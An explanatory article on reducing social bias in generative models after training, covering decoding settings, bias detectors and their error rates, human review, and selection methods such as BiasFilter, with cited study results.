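# Correcting bias in generative models at inference time: detecting, filtering and rewriting outputs after training

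## What is corrected, and where a correction can act

Bias correction at inference time refers to methods for reducing social bias in a generative model's output without changing the model. A generative model turns a request, called the prompt, into text, an image or a video. Its response depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that developers adjust during training until the model reproduces the patterns in a huge collection of human writing or pictures. Some of those patterns are stereotypes, and others are imbalances in who appears. Inference time is the period after training, when people use the model. A correction at that stage can alter the prompt, the generation process or the finished result, but it doesn't change the weights.

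### How a model produces text and images

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for a setting known as temperature, the probability of that token is

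$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Decoding repeatedly chooses a token from the model's next-token probabilities until the text is complete. Suppose that after the words "The engineer said that" a model gives "he" a probability of 80%, "she" 15% and "they" 5%. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so many runs would roughly reproduce them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would increase the share of "he" from 80% to 100%. When sampling, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "he" to about 96%, while a temperature of 2 reduces it to about 59%. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would exclude "they".

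Temperature changes how often the decoder picks less likely tokens but, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, it doesn't change what the model has learned. The engineer's numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies generally, so settings that developers choose for fluency and variety also affect how often each group appears in the output.

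Most image generators are diffusion models. A text encoder first converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The generator then starts from random noise and, guided by the embedding, removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains, typically after a few dozen steps. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it into pixels at the end. Newer "flow" models also work in steps, but they compute a direction from noise to picture instead of an amount of noise to remove. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different, so an image model, like a language model, has a range of possible outputs for each prompt, some far more likely than others.

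Bias can enter at several places along this path. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) write that the encoder may place "doctor" close to "male" before any image exists. The network that removes the noise can then exaggerate an imbalance in its training data. In one case they cite, about 10% of the results for the prompt "engineer" were women, although women made up 25% of the training examples. Compression may also add bias by discarding details that were rare in training, such as particular skin tones.

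### Two kinds of harm

In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural differences in power. They stress that the word "bias" expresses a value judgment, and that no single specification of fairness suits every application.

Representational harm comes from how a model portrays a group. Slurs and stereotypes, such as a link between "Muslim" and "terrorist", are the obvious cases. Gallegos and colleagues also count less obvious cases, including the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people, and the reply "I'm sorry to hear that" to someone who has mentioned being an autistic dad. Poorer handling of African-American English is also a representational harm.

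Allocational harm concerns who receives jobs, loans, medical care or other resources. A model that screens job applications can cause it without mentioning any group, because other details in an application can stand in for race or sex. The UK Government's guidance document *LLM Bias* rates any system that influences hiring, lending or medical triage as high-risk from the outset. The two harms can be connected. Smith and colleagues point to user studies in which images changed people's beliefs about the real make-up of groups, and such beliefs can plausibly influence who gets hired.

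### Bias in one output and bias across many

Distributional bias exists only in a set of outputs. If an image model is given the prompt "a CEO" 100 times and 95 of the pictures show men, the set is biased. No single picture is at fault, since many chief executives are men. Single-output bias, by contrast, is visible in one output taken alone, such as a sentence stating that women make poor executives.

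*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced the model Gopher, gives an early definition for language models, describing biases that are "not apparent in a single sample" but emerge over many. Its example is the sentence "The woman is a nurse", which is a problem only if the model links women with nursing disproportionately.

The CEO figures are hypothetical, but measured figures are close to them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions of the open model Stable Diffusion. An attribute classifier, a program that predicts the apparent gender of a person in a picture, labelled 97 to 100% of the programmers and 96 or 97% of the engineers as men. These are older models, but *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) also found strong gender defaults in GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, towards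 men in one and women in the other.

Even 100 pictures give only a rough estimate. For a model that actually produces men half the time, Gupta and Brown put the margin of error at nearly ten percentage points either way. The size of the bias also depends on the target distribution, the mix of groups one wants to see. If 95 of 100 pictures show men, that is 45 too many for an equal split, but 26 too many for the US workforce statistics that Gupta and Brown use, in which women are 31% of chief executives.

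Distributional bias can also be allocational. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, had three language models sort classes of 28 invented students into four software teams. Only the students' names hinted at gender. In one version of the test, each student's skills suited two of the teams equally well, and the models chose one of those two in 99.2% of cases, so almost every decision was defensible on its own. But when the choice was between core development and interface design, the odds that GPT-5.2 would pick core development were 2.8 times as high for a male name as for a female one. The ratio was 2.5 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. An instructor with one class would be unlikely to notice this bias.

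The distinction matters for correction because testing outputs one at a time cannot fix a skewed set. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) separate "pointwise" from "distributional" constraints. Let a feature $\phi(x)$ equal 1 if the output $x$ has some property and 0 if it does not, and take the average of $\phi$ over everything the model produces. Requiring an average of 1 is a pointwise constraint. Every output must have the property, so a check on each output can enforce it. Requiring an average of 0.5 is a distributional constraint, which a fixed pass-or-fail check cannot enforce. In the case of the CEO pictures, a filter that lets men through changes nothing, and one that blocks them leaves only women. To reach an even split, the system has to keep count of its outputs or make some of its decisions at random.

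Many distributions would meet a given target. Khalifa and colleagues look for the one that departs least from the original model, so that the outputs stay fluent, and show that with constraints of the distributional kind it generally has the form

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the original probability of the output and $\lambda$ is a number tuned until the average is right. In the CEO case, with $\phi = 1$ for a picture of a woman and a target of one half, $e^{\lambda}$ comes to 19. The probability of each picture of a woman rises 19-fold relative to each picture of a man. One could get the same result by keeping every picture of a woman and a random one in 19 of the men, but that would leave about 10 usable pictures out of 100. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this kind of waste by training a new language model to approximate the corrected distribution. That works,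 but it gives up the advantage of leaving the weights alone.

### Four places to intervene

Someone might type "a CEO at a desk" into a design app or ask a chatbot for a short story about a CEO. Both requests pass through the same four stages, and a correction can act at any of them.

The first place a correction can act is the prompt. Before the model receives the request, the app can add a general instruction to avoid stereotypes, or a specific description such as "a woman". If the app adds the description to a random half of the requests, it makes the kind of random choice that a distributional target requires.

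The next point at which a correction can act is during generation. In a language model, the system can raise or lower the probabilities of certain tokens before the decoder chooses one, or compare several candidate continuations and continue from the least biased. In a diffusion model, it can inspect the partly denoised image between steps and steer it towards a different result.

Within each step, the model's layers compute long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations. Activation steering changes some of these during generation, typically by adding a fixed list of numbers that corresponds to a concept such as "female". The text embedding of an image prompt is also an internal value, so methods that edit it fit best at this level. Corrections at this level depend on how the model is built. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that many earlier techniques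 for image models rely on components of an older network design, the U-Net, which current transformer-based generators lack.

The last place a correction can act is the finished output. A detector scores the story or labels the person in the picture, and the system then releases the result, blocks it, rewrites it, swaps it for another candidate or sends it to a human reviewer. The UK Government's guidance also recommends logging all outputs and reviewing them later. Such a review can reveal patterns that a real-time check misses, so it is close to necessary for distributional bias.

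Which of these options a developer has depends on access to the model.

| Point of intervention | Access needed for a language model | Access needed for an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text interface | Text interface |
| Generation steps | Token probabilities, and a way to act on them | The denoising process, so in practice a copy of the model |
| Internal activations | Weights, to run the model and change its internal values | Weights, to run the model and change its internal values |
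| Finished output | The text | The image |

Surveys divide the process slightly differently. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts, output checks and decoding together as "black-box" controls, which need no access to the model's internals and also suit models that customers reach only through an online interface. That description seems too generous for decoding. As Gallegos and colleagues observe, some users can see token probabilities while others get only text, and a developer who gets only text cannot reweight tokens.

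### Why correct after training

Developers could instead change the model's weights. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) divides methods for image models into those that update the weights and those that keep the generator fixed. Many developers can use only the second kind because they rent a model through a managed service without access to its weights. They can change only what goes into the model and what they do with its output.

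Retraining is expensive, even for those who hold the weights. The UK Government's guidance rates the computing cost of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) as high and that of training on human feedback as very high, compared with "minimal" for prompt changes and "low" for output filters. No measurements support these ratings, but their order is hardly disputed. Chen and colleagues add that each new fairness target requires another round of training and another copy of the model to maintain, and that changing the weights may damage abilities unrelated to bias.

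Rules also change faster than models do. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* says that no training run can fully anticipate revised safety policies or legal requirements that differ between jurisdictions. A company can rewrite an instruction or a filter in an afternoon and use a different one in each country.

Unlike these methods, retraining changes the model's default behaviour for every user at once, with no extra work on each request. The change also remains when someone runs the model without the instructions and filters around it.

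## How a detector decides that an output is biased

Most corrections that act on a finished output, and many that act earlier, depend on a detector. A filter can't block a stereotype that its detector misses, and a system that balances pictures of chief executives by gender can count only the women its detector recognises. Text and image detectors are built differently, but most give each output a score, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold.

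Few text detectors are designed to detect social bias. Most target hate speech or toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, because their main customers were websites that moderate comments. A toxicity detector may well give "Women make poor executives" a low score because the sentence contains no rude word. Much of the evidence about detectors comes from tweets, web pages and invented test sentences, and less comes from text written by a model.

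### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest detector is a word list. The program checks whether a text contains any of the listed words. It produces no score, so a developer can adjust it only by adding or removing words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured the effect of such an adjustment with HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of offensive terms. Without its most common words, the English list flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences chosen for their resemblance to hate speech, but only 39.3% of hateful sentences that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. With the common words included, it flagged more of both, 70.2% of the harmless sentences and 54.3% of the hateful ones.

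Developers build a text classifier by training a model to predict the labels people have given to texts, such as toxic or not toxic. The classifier then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The best-known example is Perspective, from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and many published toxicity measurements will be hard to repeat after that.

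A regard classifier works the same way but predicts the attitude a text expresses towards a person or group, usually as negative, neutral or positive. It should rate "The man was known for his many arrests" as negative, even though the wording is polite.

A toxicity score is well calibrated if it matches the share of texts that people would call toxic, which should be about 70% of texts scoring 0.7. Developers can check this on labelled examples and then choose a threshold that gives a tolerable balance of false flags and misses. But a threshold that suits one kind of text can fail on another. Sabadin and colleagues ran a multilingual toxicity classifier on harmless sentences in eleven languages, and its typical score ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54.3% of the implicit hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Its false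 flag rate was 41.9% in French and 57.8% in Portuguese.

A badly placed threshold can also make a fairly good detector look poor. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech and harmless statements about the same groups. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet a randomly chosen hateful statement would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. This figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), measures how well a detector ranks texts, regardless of the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate speech but also flagged more harmless statements.

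### Language models as detectors

Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to check text against a written safety policy. Their outputs vary. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, describe four moderation systems, three of them guard models with downloadable weights. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 gives a verdict of safe or unsafe along with one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives three yes-or-no answers and no category. Google's ShieldGemma gives the probability that a text violates the policy in its prompt. To get it, the system takes the model's raw scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No" and applies the softmax function to those two alone:

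$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

A developer can move the threshold on this probability, which Chance and Chang set at 0.5. A bare verdict leaves nothing to move.

A judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's output. It may answer yes or no, give a mark out of ten or write a criticism. The developer sets the threshold partly through the wording of the prompt. For example, Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, told models to answer 1 if a description was more likely than not to be true of a person, and otherwise 0. Developers can check whether the wording works by comparing the judge's answers with human labels on a sample, though judges are better at some categories of bias than others. A reward model gives a numerical score after training on pairs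 of better and worse outputs. BiasFilter, a method for choosing among continuations, uses a reward model trained for fairness.

These systems often disagree with one another. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes tested seven of them, including general models such as GPT-4o and dedicated services from OpenAI and Mistral, on the same sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase. They found that the choice of system largely determined what counted as hate speech. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about sexual orientation, race and gender than about groups defined by education, interests or class. A developer who switches detectors may therefore change which groups the filter protects.

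### Attribute classifiers for images

Attribute classifiers can guess a person's apparent race and age as well as gender. FairFace, a common choice, assigns each face to one of seven racial groups, one of two genders and one of nine age bands. A detector can also use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. It compares the picture with descriptions of, say, a man and a woman, and uses the better match as the label. Neither approach can identify a non-binary person from a face. Video is more complicated because one person appears in many frames.

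An attribute classifier only labels outputs, and the system must count those labels to detect bias, whereas a toxicity classifier judges bias directly. To calibrate an attribute classifier, developers run it on photographs with known labels and record its accuracy for each group, rather than only overall.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Biased outputs are often a small minority, so a detector that does well in tests can be unreliable in use. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are biased, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are biased, and the detector flags 18 of those. It also flags 49 of the 980 unbiased ones. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

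With $b$ for the share of outputs that are biased, $r$ for the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ for the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

When $b$ is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on $f$, because $f$ applies to nearly every output. If 20% of outputs were biased, 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct when only 2% of outputs are biased, its false-flag rate would have to be about 0.2% instead of 5%.

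Standard tests tend to hide this problem because they contain about as many harmful texts as harmless ones. Amazon Comprehend had the best result in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, missing 8.1% of the toxic texts in a set of online comments and wrongly flagging 7.5% of the others. Half of the comments were toxic, so about 92% of its flags were right. If 2% of the comments had been toxic, the same error rates would have made 20% of its flags right. Real text would probably also be harder to classify, since this test included only comments on which all the human annotators agreed.

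A second detector could recheck the flagged outputs. If it had the same error rates as the one in the example and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 16 of the 18 correct flags and only two or three of the 49 false ones. The real gain would be smaller because detectors tend to misclassify the same texts. All five services in the audit, for instance, had trouble with replies that repeat hateful language to oppose it.

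### How label errors distort a count

Errors in an attribute classifier distort the measured mix of groups, especially when the mix is very uneven. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show women, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the women and 90% of the men. It labels 95 of the women correctly but also labels 90 of the 900 men as women. The measured share of women is therefore 185 in 1,000, or 18.5%, almost double the true 10%. With equal numbers of women and men, the measured share would be 52.5%, close to the true 50%.

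Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, show how to undo this. With $p$ for the true share of women, $w$ for the accuracy on women and $m$ for the accuracy on men, the measured share $q$ is on average

$$q = pw + (1-p)(1-m)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-(1-m)}{w-(1-m)}$$

In the example this is (0.185 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 10%. Label errors also multiply measured differences between shares by the denominator, 0.85. If a correction method raised the true share of women from 10% to 50%, the measured gain would be 34 points instead of 40.

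To test the formula against the true proportions, Teo and colleagues paid online workers to label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In the pictures from StyleGAN2, an older type of generator trained on celebrity photographs, 64.2% of the faces were female. A classifier with an accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. The correction brought the estimate to 63.8% and cut the error to 0.62%. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, "A photo with the face of an individual", the true share of women was 18.6%. CLIP estimated it at 20.3%, and the corrected estimate was 18.7%.

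These errors are modest, but some published improvements are even smaller. Teo and colleagues point to three earlier methods with reported fairness gains of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the smallest error they found when measuring gender in StyleGAN2's pictures. Gains of that size may be only label noise. By contrast, changing "an individual" to "a person" in a prompt raised the true share of women from 18.6% to 54.8%, a difference too large for classifier error to explain.

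The correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on generated faces as on the real photographs used to measure $w$ and $m$. This assumption held up well in these tests but may not for stylised pictures. Teo and colleagues also tested only attributes with two values. Applying the correction to the seven racial groups in FairFace would require knowing how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

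More importantly for inference-time methods, the formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify the mislabelled pictures. In the example with 10% women, 90 of the 185 pictures labelled as women actually show men. If a system picked 50 pictures with each label, the labels would be perfectly balanced, but only about 26 of the 100 pictures would show women. Balancing by label therefore requires a classifier that very rarely mislabels the majority group.

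### Whose text detectors flag by mistake

False flags affect some groups more than others. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels were part of the cause. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labeled fewer of the African American English tweets offensive. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues had traced a related error to words that name a group. If "gay" appears mostly in abusive training examples, a classifier learns to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

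Such mistakes can also carry over into language models. Albert Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that filtering out text with identity terms can make a model worse at handling the language of the groups concerned (cited in Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*).

Newer systems still make these errors. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 labels were wrong. Overall, the services over-flagged harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, yet missed much of the implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) likewise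 found more false flags on identity-related text in five services. The stated reasons followed stereotypes, as the services tended to flag content about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and content about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

Sabadin and colleagues compared older and newer kinds of detector on the same sentences, from test suites that native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences mention groups neutrally, quote hate to reject it, or use profanity without malice. The English set also contains slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. The table gives results for English and Arabic. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are multilingual guard models, and 0.6B and 8B mean 0.6 and 8 billion weights.

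| Detector | English: harmless flagged | English: implicit hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

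The word list looks fair to Arabic speakers if judged only by its false flags, but it catches none of the implicit hate. Guard models did better in English, though the smaller Qwen3Guard still flagged about 65% of the sentences that oppose hate speech. A chatbot would produce this kind of sentence when helping someone reply to a racist remark.

These rates are higher than a detector would show on ordinary text, because the harmless sentences were designed to resemble harmful ones. The guard models are also built mainly to check chatbot requests against a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells a rival kind of detection, although they didn't test its product. The comparison between languages is harder to dismiss, because native speakers classified the same Arabic sentences with 86% accuracy when harmful and harmless sentences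 were given equal weight.

Stranisci and colleagues tested guard models on sentences from ordinary web text that had already triggered at least one older filter, so their results don't apply to text in general. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men, and two other guard models showed the same pattern. The comparison also didn't control for the sentences' other content. The largest gap was for mentions of Central Americans, with 95.9% flagged, but a list of sexual terms matched 99.3% of those sentences, which suggests that many came from sexual material.

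In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators in the same project would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged text. This is not a false-positive rate, because the students weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, and many of the sentences were in the sample because the automated systems disagreed about them.

The clearest evidence on judges comes from an experiment that held content constant. Törnberg wrote 20 angry or confrontational messages in both Standard American English and African American English, then asked 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 called the African American version toxic more often, and all 19 called it angry more often. The average differences were nine and 15 percentage points, respectively. The sample was small, and Törnberg produced the dialect by applying a list of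 grammatical features, which only approximates how people write. But the models came from nine developers in the United States, Europe and China, so switching to another judge is unlikely to remove the problem.

The same study found errors in the opposite direction. When only a person's name changed, all 19 models were more likely to rate someone with an Arab name as hireable than someone with a typically white name. Törnberg suspects that training over-corrected for the form of discrimination that outsiders test most often.

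A filter meant to catch bias in single outputs can create distributional bias if it wrongly flags text about some groups more often than others. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of harmless stories about transgender and cisgender characters. If the filter blocks 20% of the stories about transgender characters and 5% of those about cisgender characters, the share with transgender characters falls from 50% to about 46%. Each block may look like reasonable caution, so detecting the loss requires counting how many stories about each group get through.

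### Attempts to repair the errors

One simple remedy is to explain the difficult cases in the detector's prompt. Chance and Chang tried this with 300 social media posts, each containing a racial slur, a homophobic slur or a slur aimed at women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, such as to express pride or friendship. They tested four moderation systems and four general language models, first with a short description of the task and then with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

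ShieldGemma improved most, with its F1 score for reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines the share of reclaimed posts a model finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are right. The improvement came more from lower violation scores overall than from better distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. The new policy text lowered the average violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model would now let more abuse through. The definitions also helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They could not help LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard, whose output format did not change with the prompt. WildGuard had flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

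Even with the definitions, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's system were more accurate than a program that answered "reclaimed" every time. The systems did worst on the racial slur, where nearly all of them agreed with community members less often than chance would predict. The posts alone may not contain enough information, because the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking. When a chatbot produces the text, the speaker's identity is missing or ambiguous.

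A larger detector needs more compute, and its results are uneven. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the 8B version reduced both false flags and missed hate in English. In Arabic, as the table shows, false flags fell but missed hate rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. Sabadin and colleagues found that missed hate also rose for Hindi in Latin script, from 72.1% to 77.1%. They advise developers to measure how a fix for one community's false flags affects the detection of hate against that community before considering the fix finished.

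### Blocking or human review

Once a detector has flagged an output, the system can suppress it or send it to a person. The UK Government's guidance on bias in language models calls these options blocking mode and flagging mode, and advises developers to choose between them based on the detector's accuracy and the risk the application can tolerate. In the example with 67 flags per 1,000 outputs, blocking mode would suppress 49 harmless outputs along with 18 biased ones. In flagging mode, reviewers could release the 49 harmless outputs, but they would have to read all 67. At a million outputs a day, that is 67,000 reviews, or about 560 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Both modes would miss two biased outputs in every 1,000, because the detector doesn't flag them.

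Human review also takes time, so it suits outputs that can wait, such as job advertisements and teaching materials, better than chatbot replies. A common compromise is to let the system decide clear cases and send people only those with scores near the threshold. The UK Government recommends review queues for these ambiguous scores and for especially sensitive subjects. Reviewing only ambiguous scores saves work, but it relies on the detector's mistakes having scores near the threshold. A classifier that gives harmless Portuguese sentences a typical score of 0.83 would leave many of its mistakes outside the queue.

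Under the guidance, medium-risk systems need a filter for flagged terms and human review of edge cases, high-risk systems need people involved in decisions, and critical-risk systems need human approval of every decision. The term filter is the weakest part of this advice because word lists perform poorly in tests.

For content filtering as a whole, the UK Government rates the delay as low, the risk to usefulness as medium and the reduction in bias as moderate. These ratings, like its cost ratings, are qualitative, so a developer can use them to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many biased outputs a particular filter will stop.

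The guidance also describes using a fast classifier to monitor a sample of live traffic without blocking anything. The classifier alerts staff when its results drift, and more false positives are acceptable in exchange for speed. A mediocre detector can do this job well because the correction for image labels works equally well for flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of biased outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If it flags 6.7% of all outputs, the estimated share of biased outputs is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. If flags rose to 8.4%, the estimated share would double to 4%, even though most of the flags would still be wrong.

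## Choosing the least biased of several continuations

Blocking a biased reply leaves the user without an answer. Selection avoids this. The model writes several candidates for the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the system releases the best. The simplest version, best-of-N sampling, compares N finished texts. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of candidate $y$ as a response to prompt $x$, the system returns

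$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

A detector that makes a poor filter may still work for choosing among continuations. Selection requires only a correct ranking of the candidates for one prompt, not a threshold, so scores that are too high for a whole language don't affect the choice if the order is right.

### Why the candidates must differ

Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of being biased, and the scorer always recognises an unbiased one. With four independent candidates, selection fails only when all four are biased, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If the four are identical, the failure rate stays at 30%. Greedy decoding would produce identical candidates, so selection depends on random sampling, and even then a weak model's candidates may vary little. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, found that selection did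 worse than revision, partly because small models proposed nearly identical candidates.

Prompts also differ in how much bias they provoke. If half of them lead to biased text 10% of the time and the other half 50%, the average is still 30%, but all four candidates are biased 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% if every prompt had the same 30% rate. If a model always gives a biased response to some prompt, generating more candidates doesn't help.

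Selection also "inherits whatever biases that reward model carries" (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026), and it can magnify them. Suppose 20% of a model's stories about an engineer feature a woman, and the scorer consistently rates those stories slightly higher. The best of eight will feature a woman whenever at least one of the eight does, which is 83% of the time. If the scorer instead favors stories about men, nearly every selected story will feature a man. If gender doesn't affect the score, the share stays at 20%. Picking the top score therefore can't target a particular distribution, unlike discarding surplus images to reach a balanced set.

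### How BiasFilter learns to score text

*BiasFilter* (2025) repeatedly chooses among continuations while the model is still writing. To train its scorer, Cheng, Chen and colleagues started from HolisticBias, a collection of sentence templates and nearly 600 terms for groups of people. They made 3,000 prompts about religion, gender, age and race, such as "I have friends who are..." followed by the name of a group. Each prompt had two versions, one asking for a continuation of the text and one for a conversation.

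Five language models each answered all 6,000 versions, and GPT-4 rated the bias of every answer from 0 to 99. The least and most biased answers to each prompt formed a pair. GPT-4 then rated both answers again, and the researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. Human annotators also checked these pairs. This process left 2,301 pairs for continuation and 1,894 for conversation.

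The scorer consists of two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. One copy stays frozen, and the other learns from the pairs through a method known as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the trained copy gives to a whole answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ the probability from the frozen copy. The implicit reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$R(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

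Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_{\text{fair}}) - R(y_{\text{biased}})]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the trained copy may move from the frozen one. At the start the copies are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the reward of the fairer answer rises above that of the more biased one. The trained copy could generate text itself, but BiasFilter uses it only to score another model's text.

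To score an unfinished text of $K$ tokens, BiasFilter adds up the same ratio token by token, with a weight that shrinks along the text:

$$r(y_1 \dots y_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{k}\,\log\frac{p(y_k)}{p_0(y_k)}$$

Here $p(y_k)$ is the probability of token $k$ given the prompt and the preceding tokens. If a token's probability is 2% under the trained copy and 4% under the frozen copy, the logarithm of the ratio is −0.69. This lowers the score by 0.14 if the token is the fifth, but by only 0.003 if it is the 200th. In a text of 512 tokens, the first 128 carry about 80% of the total weight.

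The formula comes from Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, a search method for improving answers in general. They gave early tokens more weight because of earlier evidence that the opening of a response indicates how safe the rest will be. The weights made little difference in their test. GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of ordinary best-of-N 62.1% of the time with the weights and 61.5% without them, a gap well within the margin of error.

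### One round of the search

In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the model has to continue a complaint that eighteen-year-old parents seem too immature. Suppose it writes eight openings of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph each, some agreeing with the complaint and others questioning it. The scorer rates all eight, and the system discards the four with the lowest scores.

In the next round, the model writes two different continuations of each remaining text, again making eight candidates, now 256 tokens long. The scorer rates each text as a whole, and the system again keeps four. After four rounds there are eight texts of 512 tokens, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In the published example, the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-14B, blamed teenage parenthood on "recklessness, peer pressure" and similar failings. With BiasFilter, it began by saying that maturity doesn't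 necessarily correlate with age.

The first round matters most because early tokens carry the most weight. The weights of the first 128 tokens add up to 5.4, compared with about 0.29 for the last 128. Two continuations of the same surviving text share an opening, so they differ only in their new tokens. Texts with different openings keep the gap they had after the first round, and later tokens can rarely close a large one.

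Cheng and colleagues describe "up to 8 candidate samples at each step" and four survivors. That could mean eight candidates in total or eight continuations of each survivor, which would make 32 candidates per round and require about four times as much computation.

### Results on CEB and FairMT

CEB has 800 prompts covering both tasks and all four kinds of group. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 99, with higher scores for more bias. Cheng and colleagues compared BiasFilter with six other methods, including retraining the model, prompting it to correct itself, and ARGS, which uses a reward model to guide the choice of each token. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B.

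| Task and group | Unmodified model | Best of the six other methods | BiasFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation: age | 18.0 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| Continuation: gender | 15.8 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Continuation: race | 18.3 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
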